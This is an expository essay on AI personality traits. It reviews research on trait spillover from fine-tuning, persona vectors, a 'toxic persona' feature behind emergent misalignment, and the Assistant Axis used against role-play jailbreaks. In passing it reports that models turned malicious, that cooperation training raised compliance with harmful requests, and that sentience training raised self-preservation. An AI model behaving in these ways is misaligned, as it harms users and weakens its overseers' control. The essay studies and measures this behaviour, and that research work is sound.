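The best predictor of how the training generalises is the result of the same experiment on different models. A developer can use this by trying the training on a cheap model first, but it requires no understanding of the trait. Part of the agreement between models may come from the examples, since all the models trained on the same texts, and an answer written to show cooperation can contain hints of a dozen other traits. Hunter and colleagues say they can't cleanly separate the effects of the examples from those of the model.

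The third row of the table is evidence against the view that spillover follows from the meaning of the trait. To predict how training for honesty would affect kindness, for example, Hunter and colleagues averaged the effects on kindness of training for the other traits. This was as accurate as instructing the model to be honest and measuring the change in kindness. Models evidently change in characteristic ways whatever they are trained for, which Hunter and colleagues call drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, the drift across the 24 traits correlated at 0.88 with the differences between the model and its version from before post-training. So fine-tuning for almost anything seems to undo some of the character that the developers had trained into the model, as one would expect if forgetting plays a part.

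The predictions based on human correlations test whether traits go together in AI models as they do in people. Claude Opus 5.5 derived them from personality research, predicting, for instance, that narcissism goes with a desire for power and low humility. The predictions were right more often than chance, and did better (0.41) for the pairs of traits most closely linked in people. But some of the errors were large. Fine-tuning for cooperation, which ought to make a model kinder, raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations and punitiveness by 0.62, and lowered both agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52, on average across the three models. Across all the effects of cooperation training, the human-based predictions correlated with the results at −0.44, so reversing them would have given better forecasts.

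Drift may explain some of this. In Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning on other traits also raised compliance with harmful requests, by 0.56 on average, and lowered care for the user by 0.99. Drift is less likely to explain why training models to claim that they are sentient raised their tendency towards self-preservation by 1.10. A persona theorist might have predicted this increase, since most characters who have feelings also want to go on living.

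Such a character is easy to think of once the results are known. One could even explain the effects of cooperation by imagining an obedient official who dislikes people who disobey. Hunter and colleagues avoided this problem by having Claude forecast the results without seeing them. In different runs, they told it to assume that the persona account was true, that models pick up superficial style, or one of several other theories. In two further conditions, they gave it no theory. The correlations ranged from about 0.21 to 0.35, and no theory, including the persona account, clearly improved Claude's forecasts compared with having none.

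A defender of the account could reply that it applies to the actual training examples and not to a label such as "cooperation". Hunter and colleagues asked the models for their own forecasts in three ways, one of which replaced the trait's name with five training examples. The models' combined forecasts were still poor, but two of the three models were small, and a better forecaster might learn more from the examples.

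The spillover also depended on how Hunter and colleagues raised the trait. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning aimed at the same trait had noticeably different side effects. Under reinforcement learning, the effect of trait A on trait B predicted the effect of B on A fairly well (0.56), but under fine-tuning it predicted it poorly (0.18). As with the employer's honesty course, we could attribute the side effects to the trait only if different ways of raising it had the same effects. Here, many of them seem to come from the training method.

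Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona account is "directionally correct" but "far from exhaustive". They found support for it in three groups of traits that rose and fell together in all three models and partly resemble human dimensions of personality. One group, for example, contrasts agreeableness and care for the user with punitiveness and spite. But nothing they tried predicted spillover accurately, and the persona account doesn't explain why the training method should matter. They ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so some of the unpredictability may be due to chance.

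### When the network can't play the part

Marks and colleagues discuss several kinds of behaviour that don't seem to fit any character. For example, models that are good at mathematics have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues reply that the network may be portraying a competent Assistant badly. They compare this with a novel in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may have meant the character to be wrong, or may not know the boiling point of water. The number could also have some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message, and only the equivalent of this in a model would be evidence against the persona account.

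The reply is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to refute, because any strange answer could be explained as the network playing a good character badly. As with Tom's migraine, the excuse needs evidence other than the failure it explains. Such evidence is easy to find for the "strawberry" mistake. If the network also miscounts the letters when it writes as a schoolteacher or completes a spelling guide, then it can't count them, and the mistake isn't evidence about the Assistant.

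Other cases are more doubtful. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. The network could obviously do the sum. Marks and colleagues suggest that it was combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one who says "no" to such simple questions and one who knows arithmetic. That may be right, but a habit of answering "no" would produce the same conversation even if it weren't part of any character.

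If limited ability is what makes models portray characters badly, more capable models should behave more like the characters that their training suggests. Emergent misalignment fits this prediction, since it is nearly absent in weaker models and was more common in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o. Spillover has not fitted it so far, since predictions from human personality did no better for the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model (0.32) than for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model (0.35). These are only two models, from different developers, and both are much weaker than the best current ones. If spillover in the strongest models were just as unlike that of any human character, limited ability would no longer be a convincing explanation.

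## Does finding a trait inside an AI model yield a law?

Researchers can study what happens inside a language model as well as how it behaves. As the model writes, each layer represents every word, or piece of a word, as a list of several thousand numbers called activations. If a pattern in these numbers correlated with honesty, a developer might be able to measure the model's honesty without questioning the model, and perhaps change how honest it is.

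### Finding a direction

The usual method needs only averages. Researchers instruct a model to show a trait, record its activations while it answers a set of questions, and then do the same with instructions to show the opposite. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, give the calculation, which in words is:

*v* = average activations on replies that show the trait − average activations on replies that do not

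The result is a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose there were only two, and the activations averaged (3, 1) over honest replies and (1, 2) over dishonest ones. Then *v*, the difference between them, is (2, −1). To score a new reply, researchers multiply its activations by the matching numbers in *v* and add the results. The average honest reply scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and the average dishonest one scores 0, so a reply that scores 4 looks fairly honest. This score, usually divided by the length of *v*, is the reply's projection. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a multiple of *v* to its activations as it writes. Adding *v* once to (1, 2) gives (3, 1), the honest average.

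*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how Runjin Chen and colleagues used this method in 2025 to find what they called persona vectors in two models with about 7 and 8 billion parameters. They found vectors for evil, sycophancy, hallucination (making up facts), optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. The vectors predicted how fine-tuning on a narrow task would shift a model's personality, and steering could produce or suppress the shift. The vectors were not independent, since fine-tuning often shifted a model along several at once.

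Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, started from a behaviour instead of a trait word. They studied what changes inside GPT-4o when training on bad advice or insecure code makes it malicious on unrelated subjects. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after the harmful training, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that controlled its misbehaviour most strongly. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature.

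Raising this feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and lowering it suppressed such answers in the badly trained models. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models examined from all the aligned ones, and rose when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad. The standard test detected no misbehaviour until 25 per cent of the examples were bad health advice, or 75 per cent were insecure code.

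Raising the feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, though, so it isn't a feature for bad character in general. Raising a feature for satire did produce more factual errors. Wang and colleagues also knew what misbehaviour they were looking for and compared models before and after a short period of training. Finding an unknown fault in a model after months of training would be harder.

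### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant persona in three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and subtracted its average activations across those roles from its average activations when it answered as itself. The difference gave an axis with the Assistant at one end. Steering away from that end made the models more likely to invent a human past or a new name. Steering towards it made them resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

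The team also tried a gentler intervention that acts only when a model strays too far from the Assistant:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the activations, *v* is the axis (scaled to length 1), ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection and *τ* is the lowest projection allowed. The formula raises any projection below *τ* to *τ* and leaves the rest unchanged. In the two models tested, this cut harmful replies to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The jailbreaks originally worked 65 to 89 per cent of the time, so roughly three in ten would still succeed.

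The axis was a weaker guide to what a model would do next. Lu and colleagues had models play a role for one reply and then asked them harmful questions. The model's projection onto the axis during the first reply correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers. Each rate was an average over 440 questions, so a single answer would be harder to predict. Distance from the Assistant also doesn't show what a model has moved towards. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

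A model's position on the axis depended mainly on the user's latest message, whose content accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation. Requests for practical help kept models near the Assistant end, while emotional confessions and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. A projection therefore measures a passing state, like one of the momentary ratings Fleeson collected from people. To show that a model has a trait, researchers need to find that it keeps returning to similar states in different situations. Lu and colleagues also think it is probably a mistake to assume that the Assistant persona corresponds to a single straight direction.

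### Features that work in new situations

If the honest replies in a sample are mostly about money and the dishonest ones mostly about love affairs, a direction computed from their averages will partly separate the two topics. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) reduced this problem in *From Representations to Behaviors* by comparing opposite reactions to the same situation. In their neuroticism example, one person stuck in traffic before an important meeting feels that nothing will ever go right, and another looks for practical solutions.

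They wrote 500 such pairs for each Big Five trait and used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were active much more often for one reaction than for the other. They then steered a model with each candidate while it answered open questions, and an AI judge and psychologists decided whether its answers changed in the right way. Finally, they tested one feature per trait on a separate set of situations, in which the model advised a user and chose between options that reflected high or low levels of the trait. The model chose high-trait options this often:

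| Trait | Feature lowered | No steering | Feature raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 63% | 71% | 78% |
| Conscientiousness | 83% | 87% | 90% |
| Extraversion | 40% | 45% | 66% |
| Neuroticism | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Openness | 52% | 52% | 54% |

All five traits moved in the intended directions, though openness barely moved. At least 94 per cent of the answers remained coherent and followed the instructions.

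Simple difference-of-averages vectors did worse than the selected features on three traits. The neuroticism vector raised the high-trait share to 93 per cent, but only 14 per cent of the answers were usable. For extraversion and conscientiousness, steering in either direction lowered the score. For agreeableness and openness, the simple vectors moved the model's choices further than the selected features did, and nearly all its answers stayed usable.

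The selected features had side effects on tests of social ability. Raising extraversion improved expressive skill but harmed attention to detail, while raising neuroticism improved creative skill but weakened rule-following. Zhang and colleagues consider these trade-offs consistent with research on people. Some are, but with so many abilities and such a large literature to compare, a few matches would probably occur by chance. The study used only one model, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so it doesn't show whether larger models have similar features.

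### What steering adds to a correlation

One feature that Zhang and colleagues examined was active for 88 per cent of the highly conscientious reactions and 10 per cent of the others, yet steering with it hardly changed what the model wrote. Like a barometer, it could be used to recognise conscientious text but not to make a model conscientious. The features in the table passed the test that Woodward's nailed-down barometer fails, because the model's choices changed when researchers set them to new values.

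This partly answers the objection that trait descriptions play no causal role. A critic like Kim could still say that the numbers alone caused the behaviour, and that calling them "extraversion" adds nothing. The best reply in Maria's case was that people could change her belief in several different ways, with the same effect on her behaviour. There is some similar evidence for AI models. Training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance increased the activity of the same "toxic persona" feature, and steering directly with that feature produced similar misbehaviour.

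Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different directions have the same effect. For small changes, the effect of adding *v* is roughly *Jv*, where *J* is a matrix that converts changes in activations into changes in output. If *v*₀ is a change that makes no difference to the output, then *Jv*₀ = 0, and so:

*J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv* + *Jv*₀ = *Jv*

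Any number of directions can therefore have the same effect on a model's behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, two methods of finding a direction for positive sentiment produced vectors pointing in largely opposite directions, yet steering with either had a similar effect. This result is informative only if both vectors changed the replies substantially, because two vectors that changed nothing would also appear equivalent.

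Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that successful steering doesn't reveal which direction the model uses to represent a trait. One could also conclude, though they do not, that if several quite different changes to the numbers all make a model more agreeable, then "it became more agreeable" captures something that a description of any one change leaves out.

### A trait or a way of talking?

In most of this research, an AI judge decides which replies show the trait, and often also whether steering has worked. A vector for evil might therefore track whatever leads the judge to call a text evil, such as theatrical threats. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) kept only replies that a judge had scored highly for evil. Few of these involved harm done out of idealism or wounded pride, so the vector may not predict well whether a model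 would hurt people for a cause.

AI judges can also be too lenient. Zhang and colleagues compared their AI judge with three psychologists on 723 candidate features. The judge accepted 286 and the psychologists accepted 138, but only 103 were accepted by both. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that three AI judges from different organisations all rated traits as stronger when steering increased. This makes it less likely that the effect is peculiar to one judge, but judges trained on similar text may share a vocabulary.

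A direction might instead track the wording of the examples. Moskvoretskii and colleagues derived vectors for evil from descriptions, dialogues and stories, and tested each vector on all three kinds of text. Most worked on the other kinds too, although the dialogue vector had only a small and statistically uncertain effect on stories. When Zhang and colleagues reworded their pairs, the selected features still distinguished the two reactions. The neuroticism feature did so less well than before, as the gap between the numbers of high and low reactions that activated it fell from 274 to 151 out of 500.

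These checks make it unlikely that the directions track particular words, but a direction could still track a general way of sounding neurotic. Here too, researchers need behaviour they can record without using a trait word. They could steer a model towards caution and count how many cards it turns over in the gambling game that Han and colleagues used. The choices in the table are a step towards this, although the options were written to express the traits.

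### A generalisation with exceptions

"Adding a trait's vector makes a model show more of that trait" is at best a hedged generalisation. Zeng and colleagues tested it on 53 traits in two models. Of 19 general traits, such as sarcasm and optimism, 16 responded to steering in Qwen3-8B but only seven did in gpt-oss-20b. Another seven were already so strong there that steering added little, and four did not respond. gpt-oss-20b also refused to write examples of evil replies, so the usual method gave no vector for evil. In Qwen3-8B, steering towards two traits at once sometimes left both much weaker than when each was steered alone. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality cues in a prompt override the vectors.

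Researchers can at least investigate these exceptions much more easily than a shop manager can investigate why an honest customer kept the change, because they can run the same model on the same prompt and alter only the strength of the vector. In Woodward's terms, they can find out under which changes the generalisation still holds. So far, it has not held very well across different models.

### Does Davidson's argument apply to AI?

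Davidson's argument against strict psychological laws was about people, and extending it to language models is an extrapolation that none of these researchers makes. Language models look like a hard case for his argument because engineers can specify a model's computation exactly, which nobody can do for Maria's brain. A model's weights and the text so far determine the probability of every possible next word.

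Davidson allowed for strict laws in physical terms, even for Art, his imaginary artificial man. But he would deny that any strict law leads from a model's activations to a word like "honest".

Suppose a hospital adopts the rule that any reply with a low projection on the honesty direction is dishonest. Its assistant tells a doctor that a patient has no recorded allergies, and the projection is low. The engineers agree that the reply was a lie, because the patient's file mentions a reaction to penicillin. They later learn that on this ward "recorded allergies" means only allergies confirmed by a test, and that both the assistant and the doctor were using the phrase that way. The reply now looks honest, although its activations are the same. The engineers can accept the new reading and admit an exception to their rule, or they can keep the rule and use "honest" as the name of a number, which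 Davidson would call changing the subject.

Research practice fits this picture. Zhang and colleagues relied on people's interpretation of the model's replies to decide whether to keep a feature. When steering with a feature didn't change the replies as expected, they rejected the feature rather than conclude that psychologists had misunderstood extraversion.

The argument has the same gap for models as for human beings. A more complicated rule might take account of how the ward uses the phrase, and so classify the reply correctly from the start. Researchers are much better placed to look for such a rule in a model than in a brain, because they can restore a model to exactly the same state and rerun it with one word changed, as often as they like. Beckmann and Butlin describe a promising case, a direction found by Gilg and colleagues that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the usual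 Assistant, the direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. When the model adopts an evil persona, the direction becomes strongly active for phishing, so it evidently still tracks the preference after the preference reverses. This is the kind of dependable link that Davidson thought we would never have reason to regard as more than roughly true, though it falls well short of a strict law.

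Engineers can also easily get a rule without exceptions by removing the randomness from both the model and the AI judge that rates its replies. The judge is itself a computation, so the model's activations will then fix the judge's verdict on every reply. But this rule only covers what one judge will call honest, and judges make mistakes. Engineers can measure a trait like verbosity by counting words, which leaves no room for that kind of mistake, and Davidson's argument has little force for such traits.

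### Do language models have beliefs and desires?

Davidson's argument concerns concepts tied to propositional attitudes, such as belief. If a language model has no beliefs, it cannot be honest in the sense that Maria is, and his reason for denying strict laws about honesty doesn't apply to the model.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) hold that a system with beliefs and desires needs both internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act on them. They think that language models have the representations. One of their examples is a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate program could identify from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Othello has far too many possible games for the model to have memorised them. To check that a model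 uses such a representation, researchers can edit the activations and see whether its output changes accordingly.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have robust dispositions. The answer depends on whether a model's output is stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of it, and they found the evidence from games suggestive but not decisive. The same distinction between representation and disposition applies to traits. A persona vector is evidence that a model represents evil or extraversion, as a novelist must to write a villain. Researchers have to observe the model's behaviour across situations to find out whether it tends to act that way.

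Interpretationists think a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this for beliefs. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment had come out. For each case, they asked three questions about how likely something was and 13 that called for decisions, such as whether to bet on it at stated odds.

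They then supposed that a single number *z*, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all its answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision *a*, they assumed that

logit Pr(*a* = yes) = *α* + *β* · logit(*z*)

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) and *β* is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They remained accurate for kinds of decision and subject areas that had played no part in fitting the formula. Weaker models did much worse, and often demanded stronger evidence when a decision was worded as a bet.

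Smolin and Wilder had an easier task than Davidson and Suppes, because they told the models what each outcome was worth. Their results therefore give more support for ascribing beliefs to the models than for ascribing desires. Smolin and Wilder also acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models really believe anything.

Some sceptics object that there is nothing for the beliefs to belong to. The same model can play a doctor in one conversation and a conspiracy theorist in another. Jonathan Birch argues that the steps of a model's processing are too loosely connected for any lasting subject to exist, and calls the apparent partner in a conversation a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model passes a lot of information from one step to the next. For example, when researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it",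 a feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude had written the first word of that line. Beckmann and Butlin think the best candidates for a subject are the model as it runs in a single conversation, or a persona such as the Assistant.

Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times. About half of the variation in the probabilities the models then gave depended on which line of reasoning they had happened to write. Probabilities given after one line of reasoning still helped to predict decisions made after another, but usually less well than they predicted decisions made after the same one. A doctor who wants to know the probability the hospital's AI assistant assigns to a diagnosis should therefore ask in the conversation where it will make its recommendation.
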